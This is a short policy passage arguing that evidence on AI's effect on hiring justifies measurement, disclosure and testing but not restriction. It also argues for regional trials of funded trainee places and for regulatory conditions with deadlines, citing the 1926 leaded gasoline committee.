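The evidence on hiring already justifies measurement, disclosure and testing, which cost little compared with the possible loss. It doesn't yet justify restricting firms' use of AI, because AI's effect on hiring could be small, and a firm that couldn't use AI might lose business to one that could and hire even fewer beginners. Funding trainee places goes further than testing but not as far as restriction, and a government could try it in randomly chosen regions to find out whether it works.

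Each step should come with a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The 1926 committee asked for further research on leaded gasoline, but sales could continue whether or not anyone did it. If a regulator allows a product on the condition that its maker shares data within two years, permission should lapse if the data don't arrive by then.
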